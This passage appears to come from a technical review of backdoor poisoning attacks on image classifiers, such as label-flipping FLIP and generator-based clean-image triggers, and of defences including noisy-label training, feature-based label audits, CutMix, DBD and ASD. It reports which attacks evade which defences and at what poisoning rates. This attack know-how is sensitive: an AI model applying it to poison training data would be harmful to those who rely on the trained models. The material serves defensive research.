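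A version of the attack called softFLIP avoids this by giving the student the soft labels from FLIP's second step. Raising a parameter $\alpha$ moves these labels towards the correct ones, which they match at $\alpha = 1$. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.97% and attack success was 98.7% at $\alpha = 0$. These figures were 93.67% and 86.1% at $\alpha = 0.8$, and 93.91% and 33.6% at $\alpha = 0.9$.

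Rounding the labels at $\alpha = 0.8$ to single classes cut attack success from 86.1% to 57.3%, so part of the attack depends on the smaller probabilities in each label. A defence that checks only whether each label's most probable class is correct would miss that part.

### Natural image features as triggers

FLIP must use a trigger that the attacker chose beforehand. An attacker can instead look for a feature that some training images already have, relabel those images, and later add the same feature to other images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) does this with a weighted sum of the pixels in the bottom right 3×3 square, relabelling the 5% of training images with the highest sums. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, the network assigned the target class to 89.9% of test images that naturally had the feature, but to only 48.2% of those the attacker had altered to have it.

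That paper suggests that complicated augmentation could disrupt the attack, but doesn't test this. Calculation supports the idea, since 40% of random crops would entirely remove a 3×3 trigger in the corner. View consistency might therefore weaken this label-only attack.

A stronger attack finds features that survive such changes. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trains a generator to produce two versions of each image, one with some feature and one without it. One network checks that the results look like real images, while another learns to tell the two versions apart. The generator also receives the image's true class, which encourages it to use a feature unrelated to the class, such as the background colour. The attacker relabels the real training images that show the feature most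 clearly, and at test time uses the generator to add the feature to other images.

Across six datasets, this attack succeeded 92.1% of the time on average at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10 it still succeeded 98.5% of the time at a rate of 0.1%, or about 45 wrong labels. Earlier label-only attacks needed a poisoning rate of 10% to succeed 50.9% of the time on average, and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points. The comparison slightly favours the new attack, because the attacker can choose a trigger that suits the data. The attacker must also run every test image through the generator and supply its true class.

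Augmenting the training images did little to prevent the attack. It still succeeded 97.6% of the time with colour shifts and 100% of the time with affine transformations (such as rotation and scaling). View consistency should therefore also do little to prevent it, since the feature would be present in both copies. This is only an inference, because augmentation by itself does not penalise different predictions for the two copies.

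### Noisy-label methods against the new attack

Xu and colleagues tested the attack against five noisy-training methods. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 100% of the time against all five. The table gives the other results in per cent, starting with the method that left the weakest backdoor on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
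| Self-paced learning (starts with low-loss images) | 78.2 | 67.2 | 91.9 |
| DivideMix | 86.7 | 73.4 | 92.1 |
| Perturbation-robust learning | 87.6 | 66.8 | 89.7 |
| MentorMix (selects and mixes images) | 92.7 | 69.0 | 89.9 |
| Bootstrapping (mixes labels with the network's predictions) | 93.9 | 57.6 | 88.4 |

The CIFAR-100 results are slightly better if these tests used the paper's default poisoning rate of 1%, at which the undefended attack succeeded 96.7% of the time. Self-paced learning would then have lowered the attack's success rate by about 18 points and DivideMix by about ten.

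The DivideMix row is the most relevant because the method trains suspect images towards predictions averaged over several altered copies, which is a form of view consistency. But DivideMix also sorts images by loss and mixes them, and Xu and colleagues did not test these parts separately. The result shows that a system with a consistency component can fail completely, but not whether that component helped or hurt.

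Xu and colleagues suggest that these methods are designed for random errors, whereas their wrong labels follow a pattern that the network can learn. They observed the same problem with CleanLab, a tool based on Confident Learning, which uses a model's predicted probabilities to find labels that are probably wrong. The network gave many poisoned labels probabilities at least as high as those it gave correct labels. In the conference paper they conclude that label cleaning is ineffective, but in a revised version they limit this to the model, data and CleanLab settings that they tested.

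The network also learns in a different order than in ordinary memorisation. After four epochs, the backdoor worked on nearly 100% of triggered test images, while the network was still slow to fit the relabelled training images. One plausible reason is that the generator adds the feature more strongly than it occurs in real photographs, so the network could respond to the strong version before it has fully fitted the weak one. If so, a regulariser that only stops the network from memorising individual wrong labels could act too late to prevent the backdoor.

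This delay also defeats Anti-Backdoor Learning, which relies on the network fitting poisoned images quickly. That defence left attack success at 100% and clean accuracy at 69.3%. Of the nine recent backdoor defences that Xu and colleagues tested, only one brought attack success below 70%. It looks for training images whose predicted class stays the same when their pixel values are scaled up, and it reduced attack success to 23.9% at 91.5% clean accuracy. View consistency trains the network to make stable predictions, which this defence treats as a sign of poison.

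Label noise can also defeat loss-based selection without any trigger. In *BadLabel* (2023), Zhang, Song and colleagues flip labels so that the losses of wrongly and correctly labelled images are indistinguishable, which sharply lowers the accuracy of existing noisy-label methods. Their remedy perturbs the labels in every epoch until the losses separate again. The noise is meant to reduce accuracy, so these results do not measure a backdoor.

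### The same check in different features

Most label audits (checks for wrong labels before the final training run) use the features of a network already trained on the suspect labels. To test whether this is why they fail, Dey and Islam changed only the features and kept the poisoned labels and the checks fixed. They used FLIP with 1,500 flipped labels, the sinusoidal trigger and a ResNet-32.

Their neighbour check gives image $i$ the score

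$$d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{NN}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_j \ne \tilde{y}_i]$$

which is the share of its $k = 20$ nearest neighbours whose given label $\tilde{y}_j$ differs from its own. A high score suggests a wrong label. They measured the check by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), here the probability that a flipped image gets a higher score than a correctly labelled one. As before, 0.5 is no better than chance.

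For dogs relabelled as cats, the results were:

- **0.546** in the features of the poisoned network.
- **0.967** in the features of DINOv2, a public image network that learned from images without labels. Dey and Islam kept it frozen, so the flipped labels could not affect it.
- **0.995** in the features of another ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels.

A defender could not obtain the 0.995, because training that network requires the correct labels. But the result rules out the explanation that a small classifier's features are bad for finding wrong labels, since they are excellent for this until the network fits the poisoned labels.

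Dey and Islam also tested a prototype audit, which compares each image with the average features of every class:

$$p_i = \max_c\, f_i\cdot\mu_c \;-\; f_i\cdot\mu_{\tilde{y}_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the image's feature vector and $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, both scaled to length one. The score is zero if the given label is the best match and positive if another class fits better. The averages include the flipped images, so a trimmed version drops the 20% of each class farthest from its average and computes the average again.

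The next table uses a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of flagged images whose labels were flipped, averaged down the audit's ranked list. A random order would score about 0.03 because 3% of the labels are flipped.

| Features | Neighbour check, truck to deer | Prototype audit, truck to deer | Neighbour check, dog to cat | Prototype audit, dog to cat |
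|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Network trained on clean labels | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The poisoned network's loss is also poor at identifying flipped labels, as it often is at identifying triggered images. To remove 90% of the dogs with flipped labels by deleting the images with the highest loss, a defender would also have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images. With the prototype audit in DINOv2's features, the defender would have to delete 2,082 correctly labelled images to remove the same share.

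The poisoned network's features do contain a trace of the attack. Activation clustering, which splits each labelled class into two groups without otherwise using the labels, separated flipped dogs from real cats with an AUROC of 0.903 in these features, compared with 0.122 in DINOv2's. The poisoned network therefore seems to group the flipped dogs separately within the "cat" class. This would also explain why the neighbour check fails in the poisoned network's features, since a flipped dog's nearest neighbours would be other flipped dogs with the same wrong label.

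### The price of deletion

SPECTRE can exploit this kind of structure, but only by deleting many good images. Dey and Islam closely reproduced SPECTRE's published result against FLIP, then compared SPECTRE with the trimmed prototype audit in DINOv2's features. They retrained the ResNet-32 from scratch after each deletion. The figures for clean accuracy and attack success are averages over three runs.

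| Class pair and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

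The prototype audit outperforms SPECTRE on both pairs and deletes less than a third as many images. It lowers attack success for trucks almost to the clean-label floor of 0.1%, but attack success for dogs remains at 24.30%, about 18 points above the floor of 6.1%.

SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class, and defenders don't know which class contains the poison, so they have to delete 20% of every class. SPECTRE would be much more efficient if the defender knew the target class. On dog to cat, it would then catch 83% of the flips and wrongly delete 1,739 correctly labelled images, which is roughly competitive with the prototype audit.

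The audit is also faster than SPECTRE. Computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as one training run, whereas SPECTRE needs a full training run on the poisoned data before it can score anything.

Similar classes were harder to protect, as expected from the neighbour arithmetic. Using DINOv2's features, Dey and Islam counted the images in each source class that had at least half their neighbours in the target class. They found no trucks among deer, 72 cars among trucks, 82 cats among dogs and 265 dogs among cats. The audit removed the backdoor for truck to deer, the only pair tested without overlap, and left about 24% attack success for the other three, regardless of how much they overlapped.

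### Better detection without a safer model

An audit that ranks wrong labels better should leave a weaker backdoor, but the results of Dey and Islam often contradict this. In the following comparison on dog to cat, every method used DINOv2's features and deleted the same 2,728 images' worth of suspects:

| Audit | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour check | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.51% | 53.6% |
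| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.57% | 67.3% |
| Prototype audit, untrimmed | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.74% | 23.0% |
| Prototype audit, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.04% | 25.7% |

A defender who chose an audit by AUROC would reject both prototype audits, although they leave the weakest backdoors. AUROC is misleading here because it depends on the order of all 50,000 images, while deletion affects only about the top 5%.

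AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the list and separates the prototype audits from the others. But it does not explain why attack success is 14 points higher after Confident Learning than after the neighbour check, when the two have nearly the same AUPRC. The small reversal between the two prototype audits is probably noise, since repeated runs of the trimmed version varied by about 2.5 points.

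FLIP's results help explain why imperfect detection leaves so much of the backdoor in place. In the truck-to-deer attack, 300 well-chosen flips were enough for 54.9% attack success. An audit that catches 1,200 of 1,500 flips might therefore leave an attack that still succeeds about half the time, depending on which flips it misses.

All of these results come from one dataset, one network design, one trigger, one number of flips and four class pairs. DINOv2's features also represent the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10 well. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier on those features gets 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images right, and the audit could be much weaker on medical scans or satellite images. An attacker who knows which audit the defender uses can partly evade it. This weakened the prototype audit most, though it had done best against ordinary FLIP.

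### Consequences for neighbour consistency

Neighbour consistency also finds neighbours using features that the network has fitted to the suspect labels. The result of 0.546 therefore suggests that neighbour consistency could fail against FLIP for the same reason as the neighbour check. This is an inference, because Dey and Islam deleted images before training and did not test a consistency loss.

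If a dog image mislabelled "cat" has mostly other mislabelled dogs as neighbours, the network predicts "cat" for all of them, and no value of the consistency weight corrects the label. Images with only their labels flipped may be scattered among correctly labelled images at the start of training, but they don't seem to be by the end.

Dey and Islam measured the features after 200 epochs of ordinary training, but a neighbour term active from the start might stop the flipped dogs from forming their own group. How early the term would have to act is unclear. Jha and colleagues found that the training steps produced by their optimised soft labels switched from resembling clean training to resembling backdoor training after about 200 batches, or just under one epoch. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, FLIP needed more than 20 epochs to produce a successful backdoor. Both periods are shorter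 than Iscen's 50-epoch warm-up on CIFAR-10.

An early start would also need a high weight. FLIP relabelled 1,416 dogs as cats, which is 28% of the class. Suppose that two of a dog's ten neighbours are cats, that 28% of the other eight are flipped dogs, and that the network has fitted their labels. As in the simplified two-class neighbour-consistency example, the network assigns each neighbour a probability of 0.9 for its labelled class and 0.1 for the other. The neighbours' average probability for "dog" is then $0.576 \times 0.9 + 0.424 \times 0.1 \approx 0.561$, so correcting a flipped dog requires a weight above $0.5/0.561$, or about 0.89. Iscen's final CIFAR experiments used a weight of 0.1.

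The obvious modification is to find the neighbours in frozen features and still compare the trained network's predictions. One result suggests that frozen features weaken the attack. When Jha and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained vision transformer, 1,500 label flips made for a ResNet-32 gave 40.2% attack success, compared with 99.8% on the ResNet-32. The architecture and pretraining data also differed, so the frozen features may not be the only reason for the drop.

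The neighbour check gives a rough idea of how this modification would affect dog to cat. In DINOv2's features, most neighbours disagreed with the label for about 1,020 of the 1,500 flipped images, but also for about 1,710 correctly labelled ones. A strong neighbour term would tend to correct those flips but also override those correct labels. The remaining 480 or so flips have neighbours that mostly support the wrong label or are evenly split, so the term would do little to correct them and might reinforce the wrong labels.

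Frozen features could also help against the attack by Xu and colleagues if those features place a relabelled horse near other horses. At a 1% poisoning rate, nearly all of its neighbours would then have correct labels. But if the features group images by background colour, or by whatever other property the generator uses, the relabelled images would be neighbours even though the network that produced the features was never trained on wrong labels.

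## Image mixing and training without the suspect labels

Planted labels were easiest to find in features that a network had learned without them. Some defences base their whole training procedure on this. They remove the labels of suspect images but keep the images, and train the network to produce matching outputs for altered copies of the same image. A simpler approach keeps every label and blends the training images, so that the network rarely trains on an intact poisoned example.

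Image mixing has no consistency term, so its results apply to consistency regularisation only by analogy. Training without the suspect labels is closer to a direct test because it includes a consistency term.

### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and averages their labels in the same proportion:

$$\hat{x} = \rho\, x_i + (1-\rho)\, x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \rho\, y_i + (1-\rho)\, y_j$$

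The mixing share $\rho$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At $\rho = 0.7$, mixing a truck image with a bird image produces an overlay of the two with the label "70% truck, 30% bird".

CutMix uses the same label formula but pastes a rectangle of one image onto the other:

$$\hat{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j$$

Here $M$ is a mask of ones with a box of zeros at a random position, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-wise multiplication. The sides of the box are $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times those of the image, so the box covers a fraction $1-\rho$ of the image.

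In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) expected mixing to help because poison often creates a small region where the network predicts the attacker's class, even though the surrounding images belong to other classes. Mixup makes predictions change gradually between images, which should smooth out such regions.

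### Patching a whole class

Borgnia and colleagues stamped a 4×4 patch on CIFAR-10 training images of one class and left their labels correct. They then tested whether the patch sent images of another class to the patched one. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the experiment with 20 runs instead of four:

| Training | 10% of the class patched: clean accuracy | 10% patched: attack success | Whole class patched: clean accuracy | Whole class patched: attack success |
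|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 45.6% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 94.4% | 23.9% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.2% | 14.1% |

The exact figures vary between the two papers. With the whole class patched, CutMix left attack success at 36% in 2020.

Mixup fails in the last column because it scales the patch and the label by the same proportion, so the network can still predict the label from the patch. For example, if every bird carries the patch, an equal mixture of a bird and a truck shows the patch at half strength and has a label that is half "bird".

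With CutMix at $\rho = 0.5$, the pasted box is about 23 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image. A rough calculation, assuming the patch is at a random position on the first image, suggests that it survives whole in about half of the mixtures and disappears in about a quarter. The label is half "bird" in all of them, so the patch alone no longer predicts the label and the network has to learn what birds look like.

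### Testing the no-trade-off claim

CutMix protects the model against the patch attack without lowering clean accuracy. When every training image in the attacked class carries the patch, CutMix raises clean accuracy by nine points, but this is mostly accuracy that the attack had removed. An undefended network that relies on the patch cannot recognise the class without it, and that class makes up a tenth of the test set. When only 10% of the class carries the patch, the gain is 0.8 points.

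The 2020 paper makes a weaker claim for another attack, Witches' Brew, which subtly alters correctly labelled training images so that a network misclassifies one chosen test image without a trigger. The adaptive version accounts for the defender's augmentation.

| Training | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
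| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with Cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The mild methods lower accuracy by about half a point and leave much of the attack in place. The strong ones lower it by 4.6 and 6.0 points. This is an ordinary trade-off, and *DP-InstaHide* reports "only a small accuracy trade-off" in its abstract.

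*DP-InstaHide* also adds random noise to the mixtures and proves a differential-privacy guarantee, which means that changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. Mixing $k$ images reduces the bound on $\epsilon$ by a factor of $k$. But if an attacker alters $l$ examples, the factor becomes $e^{l\epsilon}$. Even at $\epsilon = 1$, 500 poisoned images make it $e^{500}$, so the theorem offers no useful protection against a typical backdoor.

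Later tests support the claim about accuracy but undermine the one about protection. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested CutMix against six attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. Clean accuracy averaged 95.4%, compared with 94.2% for undefended models. But CutMix stopped only the clean-label attack, reducing its success rate to 1.1%. The five dirty-label attacks still had success rates between 99.3% and 100%.

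The labels can probably explain this. As with cropping, a correctly labelled cat that loses its square still looks like a cat, so the network can learn the label without the trigger. For a truck labelled "cat", the square is still the only reliable clue to the label. The shape of the trigger can't be the explanation, because the clean-label attack and one of the dirty-label attacks used the same 2×2 square in the same corner. Those two attacks also differed in poisoning rate (2.5% and 5%) and in whether the images were distorted, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels.

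Borgnia and colleagues also used correctly labelled poison in their backdoor tests. In *DP-InstaHide*, CutMix lowered attack success from 65% to 15% for a clean-label attack and from 60% to 10% for a hidden-trigger attack, which disguises the poison in images that don't show the trigger. So the good results for CutMix come from attacks that contain no label noise.

### Replacing a label with agreement between copies

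A defender who distrusts a label can discard it and keep the image. The training set then has a labelled pool $C$ and an unlabelled pool $P$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)\in C} \ell_s(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{x\in P} \ell_u(x)$$

where $\ell_s$ is the label loss, $\ell_u$ needs no label, and $\lambda$ is the consistency weight.

Both defences described below use MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, for this step. MixMatch averages the network's predictions for several altered copies of an unlabelled image and sharpens the average into a guessed label. Sharpening raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to one. At the published $T = 0.5$, a guess of 70% "truck" and 30% "deer" becomes 84% and 16%. MixMatch then applies mixup and penalises the squared distance between predictions and guesses. The consistency weight is 15 on CIFAR-10, far higher than the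 weights that Iscen or Sun and colleagues used for neighbour consistency, but it applies to a different loss.

If the sorting is correct, a truck image with the trigger loses its "deer" label and the network predicts "truck" for it. The consistency term then trains the network to predict "truck" even when the trigger is present, which counteracts the backdoor that the image was meant to install.

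### Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, started from the observation that triggered images form their own cluster in the features of an ordinarily trained network. In a network trained without labels, they lie near images of their true class. This held for a dirty-label and a clean-label attack. Their method, Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD), has three stages:

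1. **Learn features without labels.** Train the network with SimCLR, which matches the features of altered copies much as the feature term in Jo-SNC does. The copies undergo strong crops, colour changes and blurring, which also damage many triggers.
2. **Sort the labels.** Freeze the features and train only the final layer, on all the given labels, for ten epochs. Keep the labels of the 50% of images with the lowest loss and remove the rest.
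3. **Fine-tune the whole network.** Train with MixMatch on the two pools, and sort the images again after every epoch.

Huang and colleagues use symmetric cross-entropy in the second stage. It adds a reversed term to the ordinary loss, with the label and the prediction swapped:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SCE}} = -\,0.1\sum_k y_k \log p_k \;-\; \sum_k p_k \log y_k$$

The label vector $y$ contains zeros, so an implementation has to replace $\log 0$ with a fixed negative number, say $-A$. If the model assigns probability $p_c$ to the given label, the reversed term equals $A(1-p_c)$, so it cannot exceed $A$ however badly the label fits.

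Symmetric cross-entropy keeps the poisoned labels from dominating the fit. With ordinary cross-entropy, a label with predicted probability $p_c = 0.01$ has a gradient (with respect to $p_c$) 50 times as large as one at $p_c = 0.5$. With symmetric cross-entropy and $A = 4$, the ratio is 3.3. Training therefore pushes the final layer less strongly to fit a truck labelled "cat", and the image keeps the high loss that identifies it as poisoned. When Huang and colleagues compared the two losses at 20% poisoning, symmetric cross-entropy separated poisoned from clean images much more clearly.

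They also removed parts of the defence. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

| Training | Patch | Blended pattern | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92 / 100 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.82 / 99.19 |
| DBD with features learned from the labels | 93.66 / 100 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 90.70 / 98.50 |
| Label-free features, final layer with cross-entropy | 82.25 / 5.20 | 81.85 / 12.19 | 82.08 / 5.87 |
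| Label-free features, final layer with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34 / 5.12 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 81.81 / 5.43 |
| Full DBD | 92.41 / 0.96 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.45 / 0.34 |

The second row matters most for consistency regularisation. Its models went through the same sorting and MixMatch stage, with its high consistency weight, yet the backdoor remained almost intact. Once the features represent the trigger, poisoned images fit their labels and presumably stay in the labelled pool, where the consistency term never replaces their labels.

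Learning features without labels provides most of the protection, and semi-supervised training recovers about ten percentage points of clean accuracy. Some of the 5% attack success in the middle rows may come from ordinary errors in which the model predicts the target class, "cat", since these models misclassify about 18% of unmodified images.

The choice of noisy-label loss makes little difference once the features are clean. DBD with generalised cross-entropy left attack success between 0.15% and 1.51%. When Li, Xia and colleagues trained a whole network with the same loss, it failed almost completely against a local trigger, though they used a different dataset and a lower poisoning rate.

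DBD lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Huang and colleagues report a drop of under two points for dirty-label attacks, but their CIFAR-10 results show drops of 2.0 to 3.1 points. For clean-label attacks at a 2.5% poisoning rate, the drop was 3.4 or 5.2 points, depending on how strongly the attacker distorted the images. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy changed by about a point or less.

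### Adaptively Splitting Dataset

Keeping only low-loss labels also removes the correct labels of unusual images. Gao and colleagues designed Adaptively Splitting Dataset (ASD) to recover those labels. Unlike DBD, ASD needs trusted images, ten per class by default.

1. **Warm-up, epochs 1 to 60.** Start with the trusted images as the labelled pool and treat the whole training set as unlabelled. Every five epochs, enlarge the labelled pool by ten images per class, choosing those with the lowest symmetric cross-entropy.
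2. **Sort by loss, epochs 60 to 90.** Keep the labels of the 50% of all images with the lowest loss, whatever their class.
3. **Sort by speed of learning, epochs 90 to 120.** Copy the network and train the copy for one epoch on all the given labels. Keep the labels of the 50% of images whose loss fell least, then discard the copy.

MixMatch trains the network throughout. The last stage works because one epoch of ordinary training lowers the loss of a triggered image much faster than that of a hard clean image, though both can have a high loss beforehand. Without this stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80% in experiments with 20% of images poisoned.

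The second stage ignores classes because a quota for each class would force the method to accept images with the target label even when many of them are poisoned. When Gao and colleagues added such a quota, the patch attack succeeded at 20% poisoning.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD averaged 93.3% clean accuracy and 1.1% attack success, compared with 91.5% and 17.0% for DBD. Nearly all of DBD's average attack success came from an input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image and succeeded 100% of the time. DBD's clean accuracy in that run was 91.6%, about the same as in its successful runs. ASD was also more than four times as fast as DBD.

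DBD failed in four of 18 combinations of dataset and attack. Gao and colleagues blame its second stage, which trains the final layer on every label, including the poisoned ones, but this may not fully explain the failures. One failure was against a blended noise pattern on a 30-class ImageNet subset, where Gao and colleagues measured 100% attack success and Huang and colleagues had measured 0.16%. The first stage, which trains without labels, lasted 1,000 epochs in Gao and colleagues' run and 100 in Huang and colleagues'. Longer label-free training might teach the network to represent a pattern that covers the whole image, but neither group tested this.

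Gao and colleagues also replaced MixMatch with UDA, which is close to plain view consistency: it trains the model to make the same prediction for strongly and weakly altered copies of an image. Across four attacks, clean accuracy was 91.9% to 92.6% and attack success was 1.6% to 2.8%. View consistency can therefore replace the suspect labels without bringing back the backdoor, provided another method has sorted the images well.

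### How many labels to keep

The share of labels kept is the main setting in DBD. Keeping more labels gives the network more correct information but also more poisoned labels. Huang and colleagues found that clean accuracy stayed relatively high even at 30%, and that attack success stayed near zero at every share they tested. They warn, however, that keeping a very large share would recreate the backdoor. Gao and colleagues varied the share in the last two stages of ASD and report over 90% clean accuracy and under 5% attack success throughout.

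Both measures therefore change little across a wide middle range, unlike in the invented trade-off curve from the first section. This is because the sorting was very good. At the 50% setting, only eight of 2,500 patched images and 13 of 1,250 clean-label images kept their labels. If poisoned images all rank near the bottom, keeping 70% of the labels instead of 30% makes little difference to the backdoor. With a poorer ranking, the share of labels kept would matter much more.

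ASD is more sensitive to its trusted images. With ten in total instead of 100, attack success was 99.1% for the blended pattern and 99.7% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. With 50, the rates were 10.4% and 6.2%. Poisoned images in the trusted set can be just as harmful. ASD tolerated up to three among the 100, but four raised attack success to 99.9% for the blended pattern and 98.9% for the clean-label attack. Clean accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases.

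A defender with no trusted images from the dataset may be able to use images from another one. Gao and colleagues started the process on CIFAR-10 with 100 ImageNet images and reached over 92% clean accuracy and under 4% attack success.

### Poison in the unlabelled images

A poisoned image can still teach the network the backdoor after its label is removed, because the network's own prediction replaces the label. Suppose the network's average prediction for a triggered truck is 60% "deer" and 40% "truck". Sharpening at $T = 0.5$ changes this to 69% and 31%, and the consistency term then trains the network to predict "deer" for every copy of the image, including those where cropping has removed the trigger.

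Ordinary semi-supervised learning, with a small labelled set and many unlabelled images from untrusted sources, gives an attacker a direct way to exploit this. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) finds that the poisoned images must receive guessed labels that are useful to the attacker, and that the trigger must survive the strong augmentation used in consistency training. The paper argues that semi-supervised methods are vulnerable to attacks that influence the guessed labels.

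*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) draws similar lessons from testing existing attacks with 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 (0.2%). One attack, DeHiB, failed because the network did not predict the target class for its poisoned images. The paper concludes that an attacker should poison images that really belong to the target class and use a trigger that survives cropping or covering.

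Removing labels does not prevent clean-label poisoning, because the network predicts the same labels again. If an attacker adds a trigger to unlabelled photographs of deer, the network correctly predicts "deer", and the consistency term links the trigger to that class.

DBD and ASD nevertheless stopped the clean-label attacks in their own tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's distortions make the poisoned images resemble other classes to the network, which scatters them in feature space. The CIFAR-10 trigger was also a 2×2 square in one corner, which a crop can easily remove. A trigger in all four corners, like the one Turner and colleagues used, would be a harder test of both defences.

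### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 comparisons by Guo and colleagues, ASD let most of the poisoned images into its labelled pool when only 0.3% of images were patched. Gao and colleagues had not tested rates below 0.6%, or below 1% for patches. They had noticed that the gap in learning speed shrinks when there is little poison, and they updated only some of the copy's layers to preserve it, but this was evidently not enough at 0.3%.

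DivideMix, which failed against the generated triggers of Xu and colleagues (2026), also removes suspect labels and still trains on those images, using a form of MixMatch. But it sorts images by the loss of networks trained on the suspect labels, much like the failed version of DBD.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) trains a second branch of the network as a decoy that absorbs the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed at 100% in the decoy branch and quickly fell to 0% in the main branch. Separating only the features of the two branches failed in every case, because the final classifier could adapt and restore the backdoor. DBD limits this risk by removing the suspect labels before it trains the whole network, so its protection depends on how accurately it identifies them.

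## How regularisation strength moves accuracy and attack success

The experiments on DBD and ASD varied the share of labels that the defender keeps, which barely changed clean accuracy or attack success. A defender who relies on consistency regularisation alone has to choose the consistency weight instead. Testing its effect would mean training one network per weight on the same poisoned images, with a view or neighbour consistency term, and reporting both measures for each. No one appears to have published such an experiment on an image classifier.

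The evidence therefore comes from related settings: penalties on large weights, shorter training, losses on features, and random noise added to the labels. Their trade-off curves differ a lot. In some experiments, the defender can suppress the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy (a free region). In others, every reduction in attack success also lowers accuracy (a steady exchange), or the model stops working before the backdoor does, or at the same time (a collapse).

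### Matching the predictions of a clean model

*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) has the closest experiment to a consistency-weight sweep. It trains a student network on poisoned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with a label loss plus the KL divergence between the student's predictions and those of a clean teacher. The study tests two attacks, an ordinary dirty-label attack and one that first perturbs the poisoned images so that the clean teacher predicts the target class for them. Clean accuracy rose with the weight on the KL term under both attacks, but only the second attack kept a high success rate at every weight.

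*Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) reports a similar pattern when the attacker uses regularisation. The attacker inserts a backdoor by making small changes to a trained model's parameters, while a penalty discourages departures from the original model's predictions. As the weight on that penalty increased from 0.001 to 1,000, the backdoor became less reliable and test accuracy rose.

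So a larger weight can raise clean accuracy and lower attack success at once, provided that the predictions to be matched are good. A consistency term matches the network's own predictions, so it could plausibly do the same if those predictions are correct for triggered images. If they already favour the attacker's class, a larger weight should pass the backdoor on, as the deceived teacher did.

### Why spare capacity matters

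Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a classifier has the capacity to learn a backdoor as well as its ordinary task. Their setting has two classes, a true classifier $h^*$, and a learner that picks the best-fitting classifier from a fixed family.

They define memorisation capacity as the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that the family can label arbitrarily without disturbing ordinary predictions. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the family must contain a classifier $\hat h$ with

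$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. If the capacity for sets of triggered images is at least one, a backdoor attack exists. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

Suppose the bottom right pixel is black in every ordinary image. A linear classifier's weight on that pixel then has no effect on its predictions for ordinary images, so an attacker can use a bright pixel as the trigger. More generally, if images have $d$ pixel values but ordinary images vary in only $s$ directions, the capacity is at least $d-s$. Manoj and Blum also give a case with zero capacity, in which the ordinary inputs fill a convex region. Changing a linear classifier's prediction anywhere in that region would cause errors on ordinary inputs.

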